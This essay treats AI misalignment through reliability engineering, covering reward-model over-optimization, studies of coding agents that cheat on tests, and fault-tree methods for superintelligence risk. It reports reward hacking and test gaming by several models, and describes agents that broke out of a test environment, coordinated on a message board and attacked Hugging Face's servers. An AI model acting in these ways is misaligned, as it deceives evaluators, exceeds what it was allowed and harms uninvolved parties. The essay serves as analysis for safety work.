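A capable agent has some chance of bringing about a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. Here p is that chance for the outcome that is easiest to attain. The lowest value that counts as safe is s, and r is roughly the value to expect from an agent that pursues a random goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart s and r are if we treat them as probabilities.

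Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but the figure depends heavily on r. With the invented values s = 0.5, r = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which developers could easily supply. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are so rare that describing a single one takes terabytes. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extended version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

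### Over-optimizing reward models

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, so the theory predicts that too much optimization will make the answers worse. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Gao and colleagues found in 2022 experiments that true quality eventually fell as they kept optimizing against small reward models.

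Researchers have since tried to work out when to expect such a decline by treating the proxy as the true value plus an error. An answer can score extremely high because it is extremely good or because the error is extremely large, and the effect of optimization depends on which is more common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the possibilities. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme quality, optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit.

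This account doesn't fully explain the 2022 result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found that extreme errors in reward models are rare, which should have prevented the decline if the errors were independent of quality. It attributes the decline to a dependence between the two, so that pushing for high errors also brings out features that people dislike. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and found that dependence does not change the type of effect when extremes of both quality and error are rare. Experiments have shown the decline, but its cause remains unsettled.

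### Reward hacking in recent models

*Reward hacking* occurs when a system earns a high reward without doing the intended task. It is easiest to study in programming, where the reward usually depends on whether the finished code passes a set of hidden tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the problem, and a model can pass them by finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per task. Gui cut off the network and removed from each project's history every later change that could contain the solution. Nearly every model still searched for it. The models typically tried to solve the task honestly first and searched the history when they got stuck. If they found nothing there, some searched the rest of the computer.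 They rarely did this on easy tasks.

Gui deliberately chose tasks hard enough to trigger reward hacking, so the result is not a guide to routine work. The definition of cheating is also broad and includes queries about installed software packages. An engineer might make these for legitimate reasons, and one of the tasks was to repair a package's dependencies.

Other experiments give very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested models that use software tools, the exploit rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks, so a model could do well in that benchmark without cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs, or 69 per cent. That share depends on the choice of runs, so it can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use. A more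 reliable finding is that the agents did legitimate work before they cheated, so neither an inspection at the start nor a check of the final answer would have caught them.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on long series of text-based games that contained a planted exploit. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found and used it, often after several games of normal play. Once one of these models had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this setup. Twenty runs per model are too few to estimate precise rates, but the results suggest that a clean record in one test is weak evidence about the next, since the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 behaved very differently in two separate tests.

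None of these cases did serious damage, because the models had little access. Gui's models ran in a sealed environment where they could read files but not change them. Gui points out that the same searches on a programmer's own computer would have reached other projects and login credentials. The researchers' restrictions correspond to a high floor in the worked example.

### Three ways to a harmful result

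A system with no broken parts can still do harm in at least three ways, and an engineer would have to look for each in a different place.

The cost-cutting controller faithfully learned the wrong objective, a problem called goal misspecification. An engineer can find it by reading the objective and asking what it leaves out. Testing the controller against that objective will not reveal the problem, because a controller that does more harm scores better.

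A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the developers correct the score by adding a heavy penalty for every power cut. They train the controller on records from a region where a storm warning came before every cut. The controller learns to run the generators only after a storm warning, and it earns a perfect score. The company then installs it in a region where heatwaves overload the grid without any storm warning, so the generators stay off. Only a trial in the new situation would expose the problem.

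It is debatable whether the storm-warning controller has a wrong goal or a wrong belief about what causes power cuts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's consistent error into the gap between the training objective and what its designers intended, and the gap between the training objective and what the model does on average. The controller has only the second gap, whether its goal or its belief is wrong.

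One system can have both problems. Gui argues that coding models learned to search for answers in training environments that had leaked them. If so, the training reward was wrong, because models could earn it by finding a solution as well as by working one out. In Gui's sealed environment the models still searched, though the search could not succeed, so the habit had persisted without the reward that produced it. Gui presents this account as a position, and the behaviour of trained models cannot settle how they acquired it.

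In the remaining case, several systems are acceptable alone but do harm together. Imagine two neighbouring sites joined by a cable, each with a controller that must keep one generator running and may count its neighbour's. If the neighbour's generator always runs, either controller saves fuel and keeps the supply secure. But when both sites install one, each controller detects at midnight that the other generator is running and switches off its own, so neither is running. Only a test of the pair would reveal the problem, and the developers could fix it by changing either controller.

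Experiments on groups of AI agents mostly don't start with agents known to be acceptable on their own. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for example, first trains single agents on a reward they can cheat and uses a stricter evaluator only to audit them. That design suits studying how cheating spreads, but the agents it starts with may already be unacceptable alone. The Mars Polar Lander is a closer match for damage without component failure, since its legs and software each did what their designers had asked.

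### Are real systems good enough optimizers?

The theorems assume a machine that searches thoroughly and sticks to one objective. A critic may reply that current AI systems are too weak or too erratic for the theorems to matter. Hägele and colleagues have the best measurements supporting this objection. They asked models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has pure bias, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has mostly variance.

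Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer on a simple mathematical function. As these models grew, they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

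The evidence is good for the tasks the researchers chose, but these tasks had clear right answers. The researchers believe the tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, and they worry that error from a poor objective would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore measure how steadily models pursue a roughly correct objective, but not how much harm a bad one would do.

Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. As an invented example, if 90 per cent of a model's error were variance and 10 per cent were bias, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance to about 3 per cent of the original error, and bias would make up most of what remained. But averaging does not work for irreversible actions, so an erratic controller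 that has already disconnected the clinic remains a danger.

Reward hacking doesn't look random either. Gui found that different models used similar sequences of commands, and the models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that cheated once kept cheating. It can still be sloppy, since some agents in *BenchShield* tried exploits that the grading system would never have rewarded.

The objection is right that a weak optimizer does less damage. In the worked example, a controller that stopped at x = 6 would leave U at 1.98, almost its best value. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result. Under mild conditions, some objective that carries only a little information about people's preferences will improve on the starting point, provided the agent's optimization is limited enough. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit it on purpose, such as a *quantilizer*, which picks an action from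 among the best few per cent instead of always picking the very best. But a developer who relies on weak optimization for safety has to keep it weak, even though a system that optimizes harder will score better on the proxy.

Analysts are more familiar with erratic systems. Repeated trials of an erratic controller would give a failure rate, as they do for a standby generator. A controller with a consistent wrong goal does the same thing whenever the same situation arises, and a thousand trials without a heatwave do not show what it will do during one.

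## Whether a misaligned model counts as a failed component

If a standby generator does not start, everyone agrees that it has failed. It is harder to say whether the storm-warning controller failed when it left the generators off during a heatwave. The supplier could show that the controller scored perfectly on every training record and that the copy installed at the site is identical. The owner could reply that the lights went out. Both would be right, and they could not settle whether the controller failed until they agreed on what it was required to do.

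### What engineers mean by failure

The glossary of the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* adds the remark "Meaningless without performance spec" to its definition of failure. Other definitions also depend on a requirement, but they differ on where it comes from. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, lists three definitions. Under the strictest, a failure happens when any part of an item does not perform as its specification requires. By that definition the cost-cutting controller has not failed, because nothing in its specification mentions the clinic that it disconnected. By Electropedia's definition it may have failed, because people can require things that nobody wrote down.

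The word "ability" also causes trouble, because the cost-cutting controller has not lost any. It could supply the clinic as easily today as on the day it was installed, but disconnecting the clinic scores higher. The definition suits worn bearings but not a machine that can do the right thing and does something else. Electropedia's *failure* (2020), an entry from the vocabulary's chapter on lighting, goes further and excludes items that consist only of software, which is close to Leveson's view that software does not fail.

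Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic shutdowns and similar protective systems, has a category that fits better, *systematic failure*. Electropedia (2014), following IEC 61508, the general standard in this field, defines it as a failure that has a deterministic link to its cause and that engineers can eliminate only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia counts mistakes in a system's specification among the causes and contrasts them with hardware failures that occur at random times because of wear. A new generator of the same model can replace a worn one, but a new copy of the cost-cutting controller will disconnect the clinic again.

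Calling a wrong goal a systematic failure does not settle the argument between the owner and the supplier, because the term describes how a failure was caused, and there is no failure unless the system missed a requirement. The deterministic link between cause and failure is also hard to apply to language models, which can give different answers to the same question. A model might cheat in one run out of ten under identical conditions, and its training would explain why it sometimes cheats but not why it cheated in a particular run. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before such models existed. A draft of part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

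*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that engineers cannot always include systematic faults in their reliability calculations. The standards therefore also require working procedures to prevent and correct such faults. An engineer who classifies a wrong goal as a systematic fault also accepts that it may never have a failure rate.

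### Four standards for one system

People can judge an AI system by at least four standards. One is the training objective, the score the developers used in training. Another is the published behavioural specification, in which some developers describe how their models should behave. A third is the developers' intention, which includes whatever they wanted but did not write down. A fourth is what society needs, which includes the interests of people who never bought or used the system.

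Suppose the supplier of the power-site controllers publishes this specification: the controller keeps running costs low and runs a generator whenever the grid fails, but at midnight it may switch its generator off if a neighbour's is running. This specification gives the following results for the three cases from the previous section.

| Case | Training objective | Published specification | Developers' intention | What society needs |
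|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost-cutting controller disconnects the clinic | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| The storm-warning controller leaves the generators off in a heatwave | Met in training, missed afterwards | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Two controllers switch off at midnight, each relying on the other | Met by each alone | Met by each | Met by each alone, missed by the pair | Missed |

"Everything worked" accurately describes the cost-cutting controller if we judge it by the score or by the published text. It saved money, and it ran a generator for every customer who was still connected.

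The claim is much weaker for the storm-warning controller. Its developers included a heavy penalty for power cuts in the objective, and the controller would score badly if they applied that objective to the heatwave. It met the objective only on the records they had.

With the two neighbouring controllers, whether anything failed depends on whether the inspector examines each controller or the pair. Each controller read its neighbour's status correctly and did what the specification allowed, but together they left both sites dark. If the specification had required a result, such as "a generator is running at one of the two sites", the pair would have violated it that night. The claim that nothing failed therefore depends partly on the supplier's decision to write rules for each controller instead of a required result for the pair.

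The clinic shows why the developers' intention and society's needs must be considered separately. Suppose the site's owners knew the clinic would lose power but preferred the savings, and the developers built the controller to suit them. The controller would then meet its objective, its specification and the developers' intention, and only the patients would have grounds for complaint. No test the developers designed would reveal a fault, because their aim caused the harm.

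Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reach the same boundary through hazard analysis. They study an AI coding agent used inside the company that developed it. If a model is stolen, the company loses intellectual property, while for society the theft may mean uncontrolled proliferation. They analyze only the company's losses because mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements. That boundary is sensible for an engineer at the company, but a regulator who adopted it would leave out losses to the people regulation exists to protect.

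The standards that catch more harm are also harder to apply. A computer can check a training score in seconds, and a lawyer can compare behaviour with a published document in an afternoon. But developers often realise what they intended only after they see behaviour they didn't intend, and people disagree about what society needs even after an accident.

### The case for calling it a failure, and the case against

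Some safety engineers list misalignment among the ordinary ways a model can go wrong, next to false answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). On this view, older methods already cover a wrong goal, because the analyst can treat it as a way the model fails, estimate how likely and how harmful it is, and try to reduce the risk. An accident then happens without any failure only when the model, its permissions and its human supervisors each work as intended but together cause harm.

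Carlucci and colleagues divide the subject in much the same way. They observe that most existing frameworks concentrate on misalignment in the model, and they look instead for hazards in how the model, staff, code review and monitoring affect one another. They set fault trees aside because, in their view, the method traces bad outcomes to failures of individual parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Their point about gradual change is fair, but their point about failures is weaker, since fault trees have always been able to include a part that works properly on a wrong command.

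The opposing view is that a system which faithfully optimizes a bad objective has not failed. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer who hears that a component failed tries to make it more reliable, and a more reliable cost-cutting controller would only find more of the harmful savings. The people who wrote the objective have to correct it instead.

But the argument does not cover cases like the storm-warning controller, which does not faithfully optimize anything its developers gave it. The argument also implies that a roof that falls in has not failed if the builder followed a drawing that gave the wrong thickness for a beam. The builder would have a good defence, but few people would say that the roof had not failed.

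The computer scientists Avizienis, Laprie and Randell avoid this problem in *Dependability and its Threats* by defining failure as a deviation from correct service, where service is what users receive from the system. A service can fail because the system does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function, which they define as what the system is *intended* to do. Under this definition, the cost-cutting controller's service failed even though the controller met its specification.

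Their solution depends on knowing the intention. After an accident, anyone can say they never intended it, and if that were enough, every accident would involve a failure by definition. The definition is most useful when developers record what they want before the system runs, but the recorded intention is then another specification with its own gaps.

The two sides agree about what the controller did but disagree about which standard "failed" refers to. An analyst can build the fault tree without settling that disagreement. The entry "controller disconnects customers to save money" is accurate whichever side is right, while a reader learns almost nothing from "controller fails" unless the analyst adds the standard.

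### One model, three scores

Disagreement about what counts as failure can also change a measurement. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR reports its results as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Sol often cheated, which for METR means improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and it had to decide how to score those attempts.

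Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent, so its time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the time horizon is longer than these tasks. If the analyst discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent, and the time horizon is exactly their length.

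METR's own results differed far more:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test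 scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's usual rule judges each attempt by what the task's designers intended, so it counts a cheat as a failure. The alternative, counting cheats as successes, follows the automatic score. The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants working software should treat a cheat as a failure. But finding and using a flaw in the environment is a skill that matters for safety, and the usual rule scores it as zero, so an analyst who wants to know what a model can do would miss it. The usual rule also doesn't show what the model could have done honestly, since Sol may have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on.

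### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can discover and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, which could run commands and pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI intended most of them to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents instead began communicating, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

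*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts and could redact non-public information from their report. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

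The published reports allow a rough sorting of the parts:

| Part | What happened | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Server that supplied software to the agents, as a shared store | Agents could leave messages there for one another | No, since its makers had not designed it to keep users apart |
| The same server, as a barrier to the internet | It had unknown security flaws, and agents got past it | Yes |
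| ExploitGym tasks | Some had no solution | Yes |
| Safeguards used in OpenAI's products | OpenAI had left them off to measure the models' full ability | No, they were absent |
| Automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning | It did not cover these tests | No, it was absent |
| Security alarm on 27 June | It detected suspicious activity | No |
| Response to that alarm | Staff advised that the test could continue | Yes, judged by what OpenAI now wants |
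| The models | They attacked outside systems | It depends on the standard |

Several entries would suit an ordinary fault tree. The security flaws are defects in a product, and the impossible tasks are defects in a test. The missing monitoring fits Leveson's type of accident, in which a necessary control does not exist. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a server failure in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".

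The models are harder to classify because, measured by the rewards they received in training, their behaviour had often been successful. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing parts of the computer system unrelated to their task, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

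During the incident, however, the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer to their task by illegitimate means, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it. In their written reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the program would also check how they had obtained the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to work out how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. The evidence for a motive comes largely from the agents' own reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. On either account, an agent that faithfully optimized the actual score would have submitted its answer and stopped. The incident is therefore a poor example of a system that perfectly pursues a bad objective, and looks more like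 a habit that raised scores in training and persisted when it no longer did.

A published specification is of limited help here. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it ran without the instructions and safeguards used in OpenAI's products. If a developer writes its specification for products, it is unclear whether such a prototype has to comply with it.

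The models plainly failed to do what their developers intended. OpenAI writes that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Many agents described the attack in their reasoning as outside the scope of the task before they joined it, and some agents declined to take part. The models also failed by the standard of what society needs, because the attack damaged the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

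Neither position on misalignment fully explains the incident. Those who treat misalignment as a component failure can point to the rewards in training. OpenAI proposes rewarding agents for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, which is the type of design change that a systematic failure calls for. But OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of ChatGPT. An engineer who blames the model alone has to explain this difference. The agents also influenced one another. In one case an agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorized and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go.

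OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In a fault tree these would go under an AND gate, but they were not independent. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for help, which they found on the message board.

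## Five ways to write a wrong goal into a fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a large fault tree, called ASI-PATH, for a disaster that a machine causes by pursuing unsafe goals. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the hypothetical scenario, people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself, a process Barrett and Baum call takeoff, until it could dominate the world. It then causes a global catastrophe.

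### A fault tree for superintelligence

The catastrophe in ASI-PATH needs six conditions, all under AND gates:

- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, meaning that no measure keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

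Barrett and Baum go into most detail on the human attempts. Some designers would prove mathematically, before launch, that the goals are safe. Others would shape the goals by reward and punishment while the AI grows. A catch-all covers everything else. Each type of attempt can fail in five ways:

- *No attempt*: nobody tries it.
- *Theory failure*: the idea behind the attempt is flawed, for example because the designers choose a goal that proves unsafe.
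- *Implementation failure*: the idea is sound, but a coding error or a hardware glitch spoils it.
- *Adversary failure*: somebody interferes, such as a rogue member of the team, a competitor or another AI.
- *Other failure*.

An OR gate joins the five, so any one is enough to defeat that type of attempt. Each can happen before or during takeoff, so the three types of attempt give 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events at the bottom of this branch.

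Barrett and Baum's example of theory failure is a case of goal misspecification, in which an AI with the goal of playing chess well causes a catastrophe by hoarding the world's resources to play better. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to place, because the designers chose a sound objective and the code may contain no error. An analyst would have to count a mistaken belief about training as a flawed theory, or else use "other failure". Barrett and Baum mention a worry that designers may wrongly expect an AI's goals to stay safe outside its training environment, but their fault tree has no separate event for it.

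They also drew this branch a second way, listing safety measures instead of types of failure. Designers could build safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and other measures into the seed AI. People could take further measures during takeoff. Barrett and Baum did not know how these measures combine, so they marked two of the gates "AND/OR?".

If any one measure is enough for safety, the goals become unsafe only when every measure fails, so the gate is an AND. For example, an AI that stays open to correction may not need safe goals at launch. If safety requires every measure, one failure makes the goals unsafe, so the gate is an OR. For instance, goals that are safe at launch may be useless if they change during takeoff.

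To illustrate how much depends on this, suppose that each of the four built-in measures has a 0.2 chance of failing, that the measures during takeoff together have the same chance, and that all five failures are independent.

| Gate for the four built-in measures | Gate joining them to the measures during takeoff | Minimal cut sets | Chance that the goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | One set of five failures | 0.0003 |
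| AND | OR | One set of four failures and one single failure | 0.20 |
| OR | AND | Four pairs of failures | 0.12 |
| OR | OR | Five single failures | 0.67 |

The highest result is about 2,100 times the lowest, although the probabilities of the five failures never change. Barrett and Baum suggest considering every combination of gates and perhaps giving each one a probability. Equal weights would give an average of 0.25 here, which would hide how little the analyst knows. Barrett and Baum put no numbers into their own tree because they thought many of the values were too uncertain.

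They nevertheless conclude that established methods suit this risk. They accept that losing control to a machine would be new, but argue that the danger still consists of pathways, events and conditions in which people interact with technology, so analysing it is "not fundamentally different" from analysing other technological disasters.

They are right that fault tree notation can hold such events. But a reactor engineer can work out from the design whether one pump is enough to cool the core, and nobody can yet do the same for a safety measure meant to keep a superintelligence's goals safe. Ten years later, Jackson and colleagues favour adapting the older methods much more heavily. They praise a framework, whose lead developer is one of their co-authors, that produces bands of risk instead of exact probabilities from failure records. The framework also requires analysts to look for hazards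 that come from an AI's competence as well as its incompetence.

### A smaller tree to redraw

A tree with thirty events is too large for comparing ways to draw a wrong goal, so this section uses one with three. Its top event is that the clinic at the end of the power site's line loses power for an hour. The tree leaves out every cause except the controller, including storms and worn cables.

```
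The clinic spends an hour without power  [AND]
├── G: the controller has a wrong goal
├── R: its reach lets it leave the clinic without power
└── S: safeguards do not restore the supply in time
```

As an equation, T = G · R · S. There is one minimal cut set, {G, R, S}.

Vesely and colleagues provide several symbols for events at the bottom of a tree. An analyst can also develop G further as a command fault, in which a component works properly but receives a wrong instruction. Each choice commits the analyst to a different claim about the controller.

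| How the analyst draws G | What the analyst claims | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| Basic event (a circle) | The wrong goal is a fault whose causes this tree does not need | {G, R, S} |
| Undeveloped event (a diamond) | It has causes, but they matter too little or the information is missing | {G, R, S} |
| Condition on an INHIBIT gate (an ellipse) | It is a standing state that allows something else to do harm | {G, R, S} |
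| External event (a house) | It is normal, and the analyst expects it | {R, S}, or {S} if the owners intended the reach |
| Command fault, traced upstream | Its causes lie in the work of whoever set the objective or ran the training | One or more for each upstream cause |

Four tests help to judge these drawings:

- Is G a yes-or-no event? The algebra allows nothing in between.
- Is it reasonable to stop developing the tree there? Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend going deep enough to identify how events depend on one another, and no deeper than the data and the purpose of the analysis justify.
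- Does the analyst know what would make G false? The counterpart of a cut set is a *path set*, a set of events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not happen. Here {G} is a path set by itself, so showing that G is false would prove the clinic safe from the controller. That is worth little if nobody knows what to show.
- Does the tree point to the right remedy?

### The plain basic event

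If G is drawn as a circle labelled "controller has a wrong goal", it does badly on the yes-or-no test, because almost any measurable objective differs a little from what people want, and a small difference may never hurt anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also describes misalignment and loss of control as matters of degree. It treats alignment as failing when a subsystem's goals are "sufficiently misaligned" to jeopardise those of the larger system, and it describes control as lost "at least to a certain extent".

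The analyst can repair this by tying G to the top event. "During a power cut, the controller's goal favours leaving the clinic without supply" is either true or false of a given controller. Vesely and colleagues require this precision in every box, which must state what the fault is and when it occurs. If the statement does not fit, they advise making the box bigger.

Once the label is precise, G depends on R, because a cost-cutting goal does more harm when the controller has more permissions. When inputs to an AND gate depend on each other, an analyst following the handbook writes one event as "B occurs, given that A has occurred". Here the analyst writes R, then G given R. The cut set still has three members, but the analyst can no longer copy G from a site where the controller has fewer permissions.

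Drawing G as a circle also suggests fixing it with a better part or a spare, but a spare controller would have the same goal. It is also hard to show that G is false. A technician can show that a generator works by starting it, but a controller that behaved well yesterday may only have lacked an opportunity to behave badly.

### The undeveloped event

A diamond marks an event that the analyst has not developed further, either because its consequences are too small or because information is unavailable. The reason matters much more for a wrong goal than for a worn washer, because the analyst could be either dismissing the danger or admitting ignorance. Later readers cannot tell which unless the analyst writes the reason beside the symbol.

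When an analyst leaves an event undeveloped for lack of information, a diamond shows this more clearly than a circle. A sensible next step is for the owner to ask the supplier for the training objective and trial results. A diamond is therefore useful early in a project to mark what somebody still has to find out. The "other failure" events in ASI-PATH are effectively undeveloped events, though not drawn as diamonds, because they stand for whatever Barrett and Baum could not list.

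The diamond's candour is lost when an analyst calculates the probability of the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues count the diamond as a type of basic event, and the calculation needs a number for every basic event. A guess in a diamond is then multiplied in with measured failure rates and looks no different from them. The diamond also doesn't make G a yes-or-no event or specify what would make it false.

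### A condition on an INHIBIT gate

An INHIBIT gate has one input, and its output occurs only if an enabling condition also holds. Vesely and colleagues give the example of petrol freezing in a pipe. The input is low temperature, and the condition, written in an ellipse beside the gate, is that the temperature is below petrol's freezing point. The NASA handbook's example is a rubber seal that loses its resilience in the cold.

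With G in the ellipse, R and S together form the input. An INHIBIT gate is a special kind of AND gate, so the cut set remains {G, R, S}. But this describes the wrong goal better. A short circuit happens at a particular moment, whereas the controller has had its goal since installation, and that goal may do no harm for years.

Drawn this way, the tree is also missing an event. An INHIBIT gate needs an input that happens, but the controller's permissions are as permanent as its goal, so the tree doesn't explain why the clinic would lose power on one day and not another. For the storm-warning controller, which learned to run the generators only after a storm warning, the missing event is a heatwave that overloads the grid, and the cut set becomes {G, heatwave, R, S}. For the cost-cutting controller, the missing event is any day when supplying the clinic costs more than the clinic pays, which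 is every day, so adding it changes nothing.

An ellipse therefore suits misgeneralisation better than misspecification. It also suggests keeping the controller away from its trigger, for example by handing control to an operator in hot weather. But this requires the analyst to know the trigger, and the developers of the storm-warning controller did not know that heatwaves mattered.

Temperature is as continuous as misalignment, but engineers know petrol's freezing point and have thermometers, so "below the freezing point" works as a yes-or-no event. No instrument measures how wrong a goal is, so the analyst has to define the condition by behaviour in particular situations and then test those situations. The tree also does not show where the goal came from, because nothing is drawn below an ellipse.

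Vesely and colleagues describe another form of the gate, for an input that is necessary for the output but does not always produce it. The ellipse then records how often the output follows. An analyst who thinks most wrong goals do no harm could make G the input and write in the ellipse the proportion that do harm, but nobody knows that proportion.

### An event that the analyst expects

The house symbol marks expected events, such as a change from one phase of a mission to the next. Drawing G as a house event means treating a wrong goal as the normal condition of a trained system.

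Some researchers come close to this view. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that preventing an AI from causing significant harm is difficult even when people give it a goal that seems harmless. It also cites arguments that dangerous aims such as self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever the initial goal. But Barrett and Baum cite authors who think a sufficiently intelligent AI might make its own goals safe, which is why "the AI does not make its own goals safe" is a separate condition in ASI-PATH.

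If G is certain, it has the value 1 in the equation, and

T = 1 · R · S = R · S

The cut set {G, R, S} shrinks to {R, S}. R is hardly an accident at this site either, because the owners bought the controller to switch customers on and off. If the analyst expects R as well, the equation becomes T = S and the cut set is {S}. The clinic then depends entirely on the safeguards, because the other two conditions came with the controller.

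The conclusion depends on what G means. The controller's goal is almost certainly imperfect, but it is not certain to favour cutting off the clinic. It is a mistake to argue that the goal is imperfect and then delete "the goal favours cutting off the clinic" from the cut set, because a controller with a slightly imperfect goal may never touch the clinic's supply.

The house event is easier to defend as a deliberate assumption. The handbook's No Miracles rule already forbids analysts to count on a lucky breakdown, and assuming a wrong goal also stops them from counting on the system happening to have the right one. This resembles the "parts count" method, in which the analyst assumes that any single component failure brings down the whole system and adds up all the probabilities. That method gives an upper bound on the risk, which can be far too high. Vesely and colleagues give the example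 of two amplifiers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, where the system needs only one. The parts count gives 2 in 1,000, while the true figure is one in a million.

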